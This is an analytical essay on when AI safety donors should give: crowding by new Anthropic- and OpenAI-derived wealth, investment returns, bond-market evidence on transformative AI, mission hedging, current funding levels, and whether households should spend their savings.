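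## Whether investment returns outrun the falling value of a donated dollar

A small donor's gift barely changes how much good the next dollar does, so waiting does more good than giving now only if her investments grow by a larger factor than the value of an extra dollar falls. If her $100,000 triples while the value of an extra dollar halves, waiting does one and a half times as much good as giving now. If that value instead falls to a quarter, waiting does only three-quarters as much.

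Crowding, the fall in the value of one donor's dollar because other donors have funded the best projects, is usually the main reason for the second number. Let G be the number of times her fund multiplies and F the number of times the field's yearly spending does. With n as the earlier measure of diminishing returns, she should wait if

G > Fⁿ.

In the logarithmic model n is 1, so she should wait if her investments will grow faster than other people's spending on her cause. A tenfold gain wouldn't justify waiting if that spending grew elevenfold.

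### Manifund's trillion dollars

Manifund illustrates crowding with a donor who has $1 billion. If she gives it this year, she provides half of all the funding, because other donors also give $1 billion. If she waits until her investments have risen tenfold, she has $10 billion. But Manifund assumes that another $100 billion a year is waiting to be given, all of it in AI shares that also rise tenfold. Other donors would then give $1 trillion a year, and her $10 billion would be about 1% of that year's funding.

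With logarithmic returns, her gift is worth ln(2), or about 0.69, if she makes it now. If she waits, it is worth ln(1.01), or about 0.01, which is about 70 times less. Manifund assumed more simply that a donor's impact is proportional to her share of total funding. Her share falls from 50% to 1% if she waits, so by that rule her gift does 50 times less good.

A donor with $100,000 loses an even larger share of her impact by waiting. Her fund grows tenfold while the field grows a thousandfold, so giving later does a hundredth as much good. The billionaire loses a smaller share only because her gift today is large enough to run into diminishing returns.

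Investment returns don't change this result, because the small donor's shares and the other donors' shares rise together. The loss comes entirely from the hundredfold jump when new donors start giving. If the shares rose a hundredfold instead of tenfold, she would still do 100 times less good by waiting. Manifund doubts that many future donors both expect powerful AI by 2029 and keep their money in cash. If that's right, owning AI shares only lets her keep pace with them.

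The weak point is the assumption of $100 billion a year in new giving. At that rate donors would empty Anthropic's three charitable channels, worth $248 billion at the flotation price, in two and a half years, and every dollar would have to go to causes she favours. The table varies the new giving but keeps the tenfold rise and the existing $1 billion a year. The last two columns compare waiting with giving now.

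| New giving a year, at the flotation price | Roughly equivalent to | Field's yearly budget after the rise | $1 billion donor | $100,000 donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 billion | a tenth of the $248 billion, at 1% a year | $3.5 billion | 1.9 times as much good | 2.9 times as much |
| $0.9 billion | a tenth of it, at nearly 4% a year | $10 billion | the same | the same |
| $2.5 billion | a tenth of it, over ten years | $26 billion | about half | about two-fifths |
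| $25 billion | all of it, over ten years | $251 billion | 18 times less | 25 times less |
| $100 billion | all of it, in two and a half years | $1 trillion | 70 times less | 100 times less |

How much a donor has to give affects how much she gains or loses by waiting, but not the break-even point. Manifund is right that giving now beats waiting if AI safety gets a tenth of this money within a decade, but by a factor of two or three, far less than 70. Waiting is better if the new donors give as slowly as the OpenAI Foundation did in 2025.

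### What would make waiting win

In Manifund's own example, MacAskill would need useful projects to multiply about 70-fold for the billionaire to break even, and 100-fold for the small donor. If today's good opportunities total $300 million a year, 70 times as much would be $21 billion, about 3% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. That growth is conceivable if AI workers can staff projects that nobody could staff before, but it is a lot to assume, because the projects would also have to be as good as today's.

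The case for waiting would also be stronger if returns diminished more slowly. If n were 0.5 throughout, a thousandfold rise in spending would make an extra dollar about 32 times less valuable, and the small donor who waited would do a third as much good as one who gave now. If n were 1/3, waiting would do as much good as giving now.

AI workers might lower n, but in their conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson also discussed reasons for pessimism: new money might crowd out a donor's gifts, a richer world might offer worse opportunities, and overspending might attract grifters or distort a field. Grifters waste grants and also make funders check everyone else more carefully.

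Waiting could also be the better choice if later donors favor different causes. Suppose only 1% of the trillion dollars goes to the cause she cares about. That field's budget then grows tenfold, from $1 billion to $10 billion. Her fund also grows tenfold, so she breaks even. Such a small share is more plausible for research on whether AI systems can suffer than for work on keeping AI under control, which many wealthy AI researchers already care about. A donor should therefore apply the test to her own cause's budget rather than to total philanthropy.

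### What a year of learning is worth

The reader of Eth and Perez's post who would wait for a 40% return, instead of 70%, was accounting for what a donor might learn by waiting. Since 1.7 divided by 1.4 is about 1.21, this reader expects money that can go anywhere next year to do about 21% more good than money tied to today's favourite project. A one-in-five chance of finding something twice as good would justify roughly that figure.

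In the break-even test, the 21% multiplies G. It can decide a close case, such as one where her investments double and the field's spending grows 2.2-fold. If crowding cuts the value of her dollar 25-fold, the 21% makes little difference.

Some readers thought that even 21% was too generous. One pointed out that there is always more to learn next year, so the argument taken alone would justify waiting until it was too late to do anything. Another drew the opposite lesson from the donor who regretted using a donor-advised fund. This reader thought that putting money in the fund had let the donor put off choosing, and that someone trying hard to give it away that year might have looked into political donations and learned sooner that they were an option.

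A third reader suggested a way to repair the mistake. The donor could find someone who wanted to support an ordinary charity, make that gift from the fund, and have the other person give the same amount to a group the fund can't support. Anyone considering this should ask a lawyer first.

A donor who waits in order to learn needs a plan for learning. One commenter advised such donors to list what would change their minds and then fund projects that might settle those questions. They would spend some of the money now to try to resolve the doubts that led them to hold back the rest.

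### What AI shares have earned

A commenter under *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later* compared lab equity with public shares. Besides the cherry-picked Nvidia example, the commenter tried a mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, with half the money borrowed at 5.5%. It returned about 64% a year, or about 35% without borrowing. At 64% a year, money grows tenfold in under five years, so MacAskill's lower figure has a recent precedent.

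But the commenter chose these companies after they had done well. A fair test would start with the shares that someone expecting powerful AI would have bought in 2021, including the failures. A donor choosing today also can't buy at 2021 prices.

The commenter's impression was that lab equity hadn't done much better than leveraged public shares. That soon became outdated as Anthropic's value rose sharply. When its staff could sell some of their shares in April 2026, they kept so many that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Investors later valued the company at $965 billion, and it was worth over 50% more than that when it went public.

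Anthropic is also a selected example, since effective altruists had counted on FTX's money too, as Dickens recalled in a December 2025 comment on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*. He thought the collapse of a young, fast-growing, unprofitable company was predictable, even though the fraud was unusual. He put the chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of 2028 at 30%, and it went public in less than a year. The estimate may still have been reasonable, but a donor who sold because of it would have missed a large gain.

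Anthropic's shares have swung widely since its Nasdaq listing. They fell as low as $73.85 in their first full week of trading, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they had reached $121.04. The next morning they hit a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

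Two weeks of trading show how closely one donor's wealth can follow another's, though they can't predict ten years of returns. The founders' pledge was worth about $100 billion at the low and $163 billion at the close on 3 December. The record price was 33 cents below the $124.50 at which Anthropic may first add shares to its Public Benefit Fund. If the price keeps rising, the donor's competitors will get more shares, and each share will be worth more.

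### Whether investors already expect transformative AI

Bond prices give some evidence about what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save. If many investors expected either, lenders would demand a higher real (after-inflation) interest rate. In *AGI and the EMH*, Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023) pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, they suggested, philanthropists could borrow cheaply to do good immediately, or bet that rates would rise.

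A textbook formula shows how large the effect could be. The real interest rate is roughly people's impatience, plus the yearly chance of extinction, plus the growth rate of consumption multiplied by a number for how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, extinction risk is zero and that number is 1, then 2% yearly growth gives a 3% rate and 30% growth gives a 31% rate.

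In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin used 30% growth as a rough benchmark for transformative AI. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest for at least 20 years but within its normal historical range. He thought markets weren't predicting such growth soon "with any strong degree of confidence".

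Long-term rates barely respond to a minority chance of a jump in growth, which is why the word "strong" matters. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% ten years from now and stay there. Under the formula, the 30-year rate would be about 22% if investors were certain of the jump, but only 5.3% if they gave it a 50% chance and 3.7% if they gave it 20%. A bond's payout is worth almost nothing to people who have become enormously rich, so nearly all of its value comes from the futures without a jump. A rate of 2.75% is therefore strong evidence against investors being nearly certain of a jump, but only weak evidence against their giving it a one-in-five chance.

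Economists also disagree about whether the formula applies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. This could matter if AI brings treatments that nobody can buy today, since people might save up for them instead of borrowing. In a model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The extra return that investors get for holding shares instead of safe assets rises from 6% a year to more than 20%.

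A 20% return multiplies money about sixfold in ten years. In this model, investors would earn that return for bearing risk, even though shares are priced correctly. So, unlike the argument about mispriced shares, this one doesn't require a donor to believe that she is cleverer than everyone else. But future donors who own shares would earn the same return, so crowding would still cancel much of her gain.

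*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines came mostly around releases after which the forecasting site Metaculus moved its date for general AI closer. Investors therefore seem to take powerful AI seriously, but yields fell where the simple argument predicts they would rise.

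Perhaps investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of disaster. Or AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving everyone else keener on safe savings. Kung and Paron offer another explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insurance against a US default mostly didn't move with the releases. Their sample is small, and leaving out certain groups of two or three releases makes the result statistically insignificant.

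Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually around the releases, apart from brief periods early on. A donor therefore can't tell from any of this evidence whether AI shares are cheap. The bond evidence is consistent with MacAskill's claim that the market has underestimated AI, but it gives her no reason to count on a tenfold gain.

### Hedging in a field that already owns AI shares

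Eth and Perez accepted holding some AI shares as mission hedging, as a health funder might own tobacco shares to have more money for fighting smoking if it increases. But this hedge can easily backfire because other donors already own so many AI shares.

Suppose all the other money in the field comes from AI shares, which are equally likely to rise fivefold or fall to a fifth of their value, while an ordinary global share fund grows by 20% either way. If the donor holds AI shares, her fund and the field's budget grow or shrink by the same factor, so with logarithmic returns she does as much good as by giving now. If she holds the ordinary fund, she does only 0.24 times as much good in the boom but six times as much in the bust, when the field has much less money. On average, she does 3.1 times as much good as by giving now, even though AI shares end up worth more than twice as much as the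 ordinary fund on average.

This assumes that the field needs money equally in both futures. A donor who hedges thinks the boom is more dangerous and that a dollar therefore does more good there at any given level of spending. In this example, AI shares are the better choice if a dollar is more than about 6.6 times as useful in the boom as in the bust.

One forum user built a spreadsheet on similar assumptions. If powerful AI came early, money would be ten times as useful and AI companies would return 20% a year for ten years. On average, AI companies would earn no more than the global market, so any benefit would come from hedging, not from betting on AI. The benefit was equivalent to an extra 2% a year, which is worth having but small compared with the gains MacAskill hopes for.

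Dickens reached a mostly negative conclusion about mission hedging in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*. In his model, a donor sells a little of a poor investment and puts the proceeds into either the portfolio with the best return for its risk or a mission hedge, which is an asset that rises with AI progress. He thought the most obvious changes to his model would further weaken the case for hedging, though he saw room to argue the other way.

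The case is weaker still for one more donor because of what the field already holds. If most AI safety money is already in AI shares, the field is hedged, perhaps excessively, and a small donor who keeps her savings in something else would be one of the few able to pay salaries after a crash. Even an ordinary index fund may leave her owning some AI shares. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and funds holding more than $800 billion follow that index, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026).

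### Profiting from what donors fear

Some people think AI safety donors shouldn't own these shares at all. One forum user compared donors who do to climate donors who invest in oil companies, and suspected that they would always find a reason to put off selling. The comparison is fair for the hedging argument, since a climate donor could defend oil shares the same way.

Tallinn has defended his policy, which he described as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gave three reasons. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money elsewhere. This reason is about Anthropic's early days, when he thought the company could have raised as much without him, perhaps at a better price. Second, he gives more when he is richer. Third, the world needs his giving more if AI advances quickly, which is the argument for mission hedging.

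A critic replied that investing in an AI company can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticise the company later. The critic would have preferred people worried about AI to coordinate against helping to start another AI company. If Tallinn did invest, the critic suggested, he could at least publish his concerns beforehand so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for.

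Tallinn accepted much of this. He had hesitated because investing might signal approval, and he granted that the names of safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit. But a world in which he had not invested didn't seem obviously better to him, though he added that the difference might still become apparent.

The criticism of Tallinn applies much less to someone with $100,000. He put new money into a young company, and people in the field noticed. A small donor who buys listed shares pays another investor, not the company, and nobody will take her purchase as an endorsement.

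The shares may still affect her judgment. If she helps to pass a law that slows the labs down, her shares could lose half their value, which would halve her future giving. She might decide the law was worth it, but she would have a financial reason to hope it failed. That reason is much stronger for an employee with most of their wealth in one lab.

Tallinn's policy also depends on being able to sell his assets. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which channels about half of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. When the critic asked why they weren't larger, Tallinn said it was partly because much of his wealth was hard to turn into cash.

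## How much money AI safety work can use now

Whether to give now or wait depends partly on how fast other people's spending grows, and spending on AI safety has grown very fast lately. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen philanthropic funders and includes rough figures for what most of them gave in 2025 and what each expects to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
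|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The 2026 column is less reliable. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, and it covers the whole resilience programme, not only AI safety. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it later took down. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. Even if the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing and Longview gave only as much as in 2025, the total would still be about $1.46 billion.

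Much of this is money promised over several years. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported $352 million in commitments in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. The year's grants include more than $70 million to one research group over two years and $68 million to another over three.

Rough estimates from 2025 put yearly spending at about $100 million on technical safety research and about $10 million on influencing US policy. Both cover much less than Manifund's count, which also includes training programmes, security and policy work in other countries. The research estimate now looks low even for its narrower scope, because Coefficient Giving's technical team alone made more than $140 million in grants that year.

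Under the logarithmic model, if the field's budget did grow 3.3-fold, a donor who left her money in an ordinary fund at 7% could do only a third as much good with it in 2026 as in 2025. A donor with Anthropic shares could still do more good in 2026, because the company's value rose eightfold. The model may exaggerate the loss, since the number of good projects may have grown too.

### Governments and companies

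The British government spends far more on AI safety than the US government does. Its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has £66 million a year. In October, HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute but did not say how many years the money must last (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

CAISI, the American centre that Eth and Perez hope will grow, received up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. BlueDot, a training organisation, expects to give away slightly more than $10 million this year, mostly in small grants. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee unanimously advanced a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million,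 but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

The AI companies' own spending on safety is harder to estimate. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, from January 2026, measured the share of their publications that was about safety, but its author warned that this might have little to do with how much effort the companies put into it. Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people, and each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total is $300 million a year. Both inputs are guesses, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

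### Whether money or people run out first

Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI grants at Coefficient Giving, thinks the field is short of people who can choose what to fund (*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, 2026). He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety within several years, but most rely on a tiny number of advisers. He expected a new grantmaker on his team to move more than $30 million in the first year. When Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, he said, that money usually sits in an account for another year. He was recruiting for these jobs at the time, but he had also just extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

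The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments that he could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million, and he didn't see why they were still short if money was so plentiful. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires part-time evaluators, sometimes including him, who look at applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that either this works and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, or the fund is doing harm.

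Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap. It may want money from other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving. It may have room to grow that nobody at Coefficient Giving has had time to check. Or it could use more money, but less effectively than other things Coefficient Giving could fund. He added that his team spends much of its time finding founders for organisations that don't exist yet, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

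Which of these reasons applies should matter a lot to a small donor, though the funding gap looks the same from outside. Her $100,000 could do a great deal for a group that is stuck in a queue or looking for independent money. If Coefficient Giving has studied the group and decided that the next dollar would do too little, she needs a reason to think that judgment was wrong.

By September, Coefficient Giving was approving typical grants with only one sign-off besides the main investigator's. It agreed to give an initial $10 million to a new mathematics institute 12 days after their first conversation. It still named staff time as the main limit on its impact, and said there were more promising projects than people to work on them.

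Some evidence suggests that extra staff find good projects rather than settling for poor ones. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical team tripled its headcount, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. The team says the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If the logarithmic model applied to this portfolio, the last dollar would have done about 70% less good than before. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of the results won't be known for years.

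The evidence of a money shortage is clearer for small projects. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, had $1 million to give away and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, and it funded 33. If all 33 were among the 91, 58 endorsed projects got nothing, and funding them at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost less than $1.8 million. By November, a call for proposals on Manifund's own site had attracted 17 projects, only three of which had received completed donations.

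Funding gaps this small can close quickly. BlueDot has made more than 1,200 grants in 2026, averaging about $7,000 each. One donor with $100,000 could fund three or four of the projects that grantmaking.ai turned down, but a few dozen such donors would be enough to fund them all.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round is evidence both for and against the view that AI safety work can use much more money now. The fund expected to recommend $14–28 million but recommended $63 million, for 115 grants, after Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a second funder. The evaluators evidently found enough proposals worth funding to use the extra money. But the chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted to confusion and delays, and some applications that evaluators had recommended didn't go forward. The fund also consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30 to 35 proposals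 because people disagreed about whether the proposals would do more harm than good, a disagreement that more money wouldn't have settled.

### The third wave

Much larger sums may be on the way. In May, Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that AI wealth would soon add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give (*The third wave of American philanthropy*, 2026). She called the estimate napkin maths. She valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $220 billion, the Anthropic founders' pledges at $90 billion and the employees' charitable money at $60 billion. If they all give 10% a year, the total is $37 billion. If the companies double in value and the donors give 15%, it is about $110 billion, which she rounded down to $100 billion.

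Ransohoff's estimate covers giving to all causes and depends mostly on the 10% figure. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $22 billion of the $37 billion, but it plans to spend at least $1 billion over a year. Using that $1 billion instead lowers her lower estimate to about $16 billion. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving forecasts a similar $40 billion a year, but TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes his forecast as essentially Ransohoff's model, restated by the person whose organisation stands to benefit most.

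Ransohoff thinks American philanthropy could absorb another $50 billion a year without much trouble. That would cover the yearly budgets of 67 organisations the size of Coefficient Giving, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. But she thinks American philanthropy lacks organisations that these particular donors would want to fund, and she wrote that without enough compelling projects, "the dollars won't get spent."

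*The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* disputes that last step. It argues that if donors will spend the money anyway, the danger is waste rather than delay, and a field with too few good projects would fill up with poor ones. According to Mulago Foundation's *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, Nick Allardice, who runs the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly, shares this worry about capacity and thinks far too few organisations can turn that much extra money into that much extra good. Others doubt the wave will be so large. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), written by an adviser to donors, recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott.

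If a tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, twice what the funders in Manifund's table expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI grant teams, or about one for every $23 million it expects to give. At that rate, distributing the $3.7 billion would take about 160 more grantmakers, unless AI can do part of the job.

### Research and lobbying

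Some donors argued in 2026 that AI safety has plenty of money for research and too little for lobbying. The tax rules make this plausible. Research groups are usually 501(c)(3) charities, which can accept money from foundations and donor-advised funds. Groups that lobby heavily are often 501(c)(4)s, which can lobby freely, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying.

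Anthropic's matching programme widens the gap. It covers only 501(c)(3)s, so a long-serving employee can turn one donated share into four for a research group. For that employee, lobbying would have to do four times as much good per dollar to be the better choice, even before the tax deduction. For an outside donor who saves 30% in tax on deductible gifts, the figure is only about 1.4 times. Such donors are therefore much better placed to fund lobbying than most of Anthropic's staff.

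Established research groups look well funded. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to a new alignment research organisation this year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced one group's commitments for 2025 alone, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Not every individual researcher is well funded, as the rejected applicants at grantmaking.ai show.

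Political money has grown too. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI regulation (Torre News, *Anthropic pours $20 mn into ‘safeguards’ clash with OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic's total has since reached a reported $40 million. The first gift was twice the 2025 estimate for all US policy influence. By June, the safety side was outspending its opponents on the midterms.

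Lobbying costs much less than elections. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first three months of the year and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records. Meta spent the most among the big technology companies. At its first-quarter pace, Anthropic would spend $6.4 million in a year, so a few million dollars from donors could still make a visible difference in Washington.

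Obernolte's amendment shows how much such work might be worth. Raising CAISI's annual budget from $20 million to $100 million would give it an extra $480 million over the bill's six years. If a $1 million lobbying campaign made that two percentage points more likely, it would add $9.6 million on average. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and the two-point figure is invented. Donors have no good way to check such an estimate, which is a large part of why lobbying is harder to fund than research.

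Anthropic's money also won't fill every gap in advocacy. A group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI can hardly expect the company to fund it, and may not want its employees' money either. Tallinn prioritizes restrictions such as speed limits and off-switches in his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but these groups have few other backers of his size. So advocacy that AI companies dislike is probably shorter of money than advocacy in general.

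### When the money comes quickly

More funding for AI safety raises salaries as well as the amount of work done. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to pay more so that they can compete for the best people, many of whom could work at AI companies. The higher pay may be worth it, but if the field's budget triples while pay rises by half, the field can employ only twice as many people. Small organisations, including those that got none of the new money, will have to match the new salaries or lose staff.

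Funding that is easy to get also attracts people who mainly want the money. Grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of its 581 applications, about a quarter. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for founders of new safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions that seem to be AI-generated. Its grants can range from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so it will probably need to filter out many submissions.

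Careful grantmakers also make expensive mistakes. One reader of Muehlhauser's post said Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and wanted the organisation to explain publicly what had gone wrong before it hired more people. Bad grants can do more harm in AI safety than in most charitable work because, besides wasting money, they can help build the technology the donor was worried about.

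The worst outcome may be funding that starts and then stops. When FTX's founder began funding AI safety, people quit their jobs to start new organisations. The money disappeared a few months later, leaving many more people to compete for the same amount of funding as before. A forum commenter guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions they would regret.

Some organisations may be taking a similar risk now. *What if the third wave is a puddle* warns that people in some circles treat the new money as nearly certain and already make decisions that depend on it. Most of the Anthropic staff's shares are locked up until spring, so a group that hires now in expectation of their donations will have to pay the first few months of salaries from other funds.

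## Whether a household should spend its savings

The donor in the earlier examples had already set her $100,000 aside for charity. Some people who expect powerful AI soon are also giving away money they had saved for themselves. Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a married couple with three children in the Boston area, did this in 2025 and wrote about it publicly.

### Kaufman and Wise's accounts

The couple had given away half their income since 2014. In December 2025, Kaufman explained in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* why he was considering drawing on savings to give more. Many Anthropic employees share his outlook on charity, and he expected them to have a lot to give soon. Like Eth and Perez, he thought early gifts could help organisations grow enough to use that money well.

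In Kaufman's example, other donors give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Someone with $200,000 can give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The $100,000 that could go to either year would add 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. If returns are logarithmic, it does almost nine times as much good now. Kaufman wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began funding it, and he didn't want to repeat the mistake.

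He admitted that Anthropic might fail or take years to go public, and that its employees might care about other causes. The prediction market he cited had forecast an IPO around June 2027, but Anthropic went public seven months earlier.

By May 2026 the couple had decided, and Kaufman reported in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026) that they had donated $142,488 in 2025, or 81% of their adjusted gross income. Adjusted gross income, a US tax figure, leaves out what they paid into retirement accounts. They gave about 63% of their income with those payments included.

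About half of the donation came from savings. They took $72,000 out of their ordinary savings, the money they could reach most easily, and put $51,564 into retirement accounts. That is a net withdrawal of $20,436, though Kaufman notes that adding taxed and untaxed money together isn't quite correct. Their net worth still rose 18% that year after inflation because the shares in their retirement accounts did well.

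They used to give much more in dollars. Kaufman's 2022 accounts show $440,004 in inflation-adjusted donations from when he worked at a big technology company. He now works at a nonprofit on an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He thinks the change was well worth the lost donations, because many projects mainly need someone dedicated to get them started.

### Three futures and a cushion

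Kaufman sees roughly three ways AI could go. It could go very badly, in which case long-term savings would be mostly useless and the couple would wish they had done more to prevent it. It could go so well that they wouldn't need the money. Or it could not matter much, and they would retire as people do now. Their savings would give them a better life only in the third case, and he thinks the chance of a basically normal world is getting small.

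His forecast for 2028 doesn't fit this scheme very well. He put the chance of disaster at about 10%, the chance of a future so good that he could spend all his time on music, dance and blogging at 10%, and the chance of a weird world that is neither at 35%. That leaves 45% for a world that hasn't changed much. He told readers not to put much weight on these numbers.

The 35% is a problem for Kaufman's argument. If wages collapsed in that weird world but people still had to pay for rent and goods, savings could matter more than they do now. Kaufman mentioned this in a footnote. He thought the couple's largest risk was a future that was quite bad but short of extinction, though he had trouble seeing how moderately higher savings would help much.

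He could say this partly because they already have a lot of money. If they used savings to pay off the last third of their house, they would have about $1 million left. Withdrawing 4% a year would give them $3,300 a month, and renting out parts of the house brings in another $4,800. The total is nearly $100,000 a year before taxes, health insurance and repairs. But more than half of that is rent, which depends on tenants still having incomes.

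The couple now plan to stop contributing to their retirement accounts as well. Kaufman expects them to have given away all their other savings by 2028. He thinks they will still be able to donate over half their income, because all three children will be in school and childcare will cost much less.

### If AI replaces wages

Other people draw the opposite lesson, that a household should save more while it can still earn. Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), which he published as L Rudolf L, is an influential source for this view. He disputed the common remark that money won't matter after AGI. He argued that companies now pay people because they need their work, but once data centres can do that work, money will buy results directly and people with only their labour to sell will lose most of their bargaining power. Talented people without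 money would also lose their main way of getting rich.

Wages could fall even in a booming economy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that AI able to do any job has the same effect as a huge increase in the number of workers. Unless equipment or technology improves to match, each extra worker adds less, so employers pay less.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that after full automation, nearly all income would go to owners of capital. Without heavy taxes on them, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Homeowners are less protected than they may think, because most of a typical house's value comes from the building and from its closeness to other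 people, neither of which helps to run robots.

Trammell and Patel did not say when this would happen, and they were writing about tax policy, not household budgets. But if they are right, paying off a mortgage is a poor way to prepare. One of Kaufman's readers had suggested doing so in case the financial system broke down and ownership was disputed. Kaufman replied that he already legally owned the whole house, and that in most disasters whoever lived in a house would probably keep it.

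Laine doesn't tell people to hoard money. In a later comment on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he wrote that the argument about personal saving "felt tangential" to him. His main fear was that governments and companies would have less reason to care about people whose work they no longer needed. He opposed giving up neglected work on AI to get rich, because he thinks the present is an unusually good time to influence the world. He suggested that people who don't work on AI build up money, skills and social connections, with connections ranked above money.

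### How much would be enough

Several replies to Laine distinguished between living well and owning a large share of the world. One commenter said that having a nice house instead of a cheap apartment matters a lot to someone's life, but having a whole planet instead of half of one hardly matters. Another answered that the extra half might buy a life twice as long.

Scott Alexander made a similar point in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He mocked the fear, common in Silicon Valley, that anyone who doesn't get rich before AGI will join a permanent underclass. He thought it preyed on "neurotic well-off people", who would do better to spend these years on something worth remembering, such as donating to a cause they believe in.

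In a follow-up, *Open Thread 415*, he wrote that if the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in shares becomes $2.5 million. Someone who saved nothing would need only 1% of the world's wealth to be redistributed to stay as well off as today. In the United States, government already redistributes about 25% of income and charity about 2%. He doubted that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune would bring much more than pride.

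This assumes that people can hold on to their shares until the growth arrives. A household that spends $4,000 a month would use up $25,000 in about six months if it lost its wages. Alexander agreed that people in the first industries AI disrupts could have a very bad time, perhaps for longer than their money lasts, and he recommended savings for that period. His argument supports keeping a year or two's expenses in reserve much better than having no savings.

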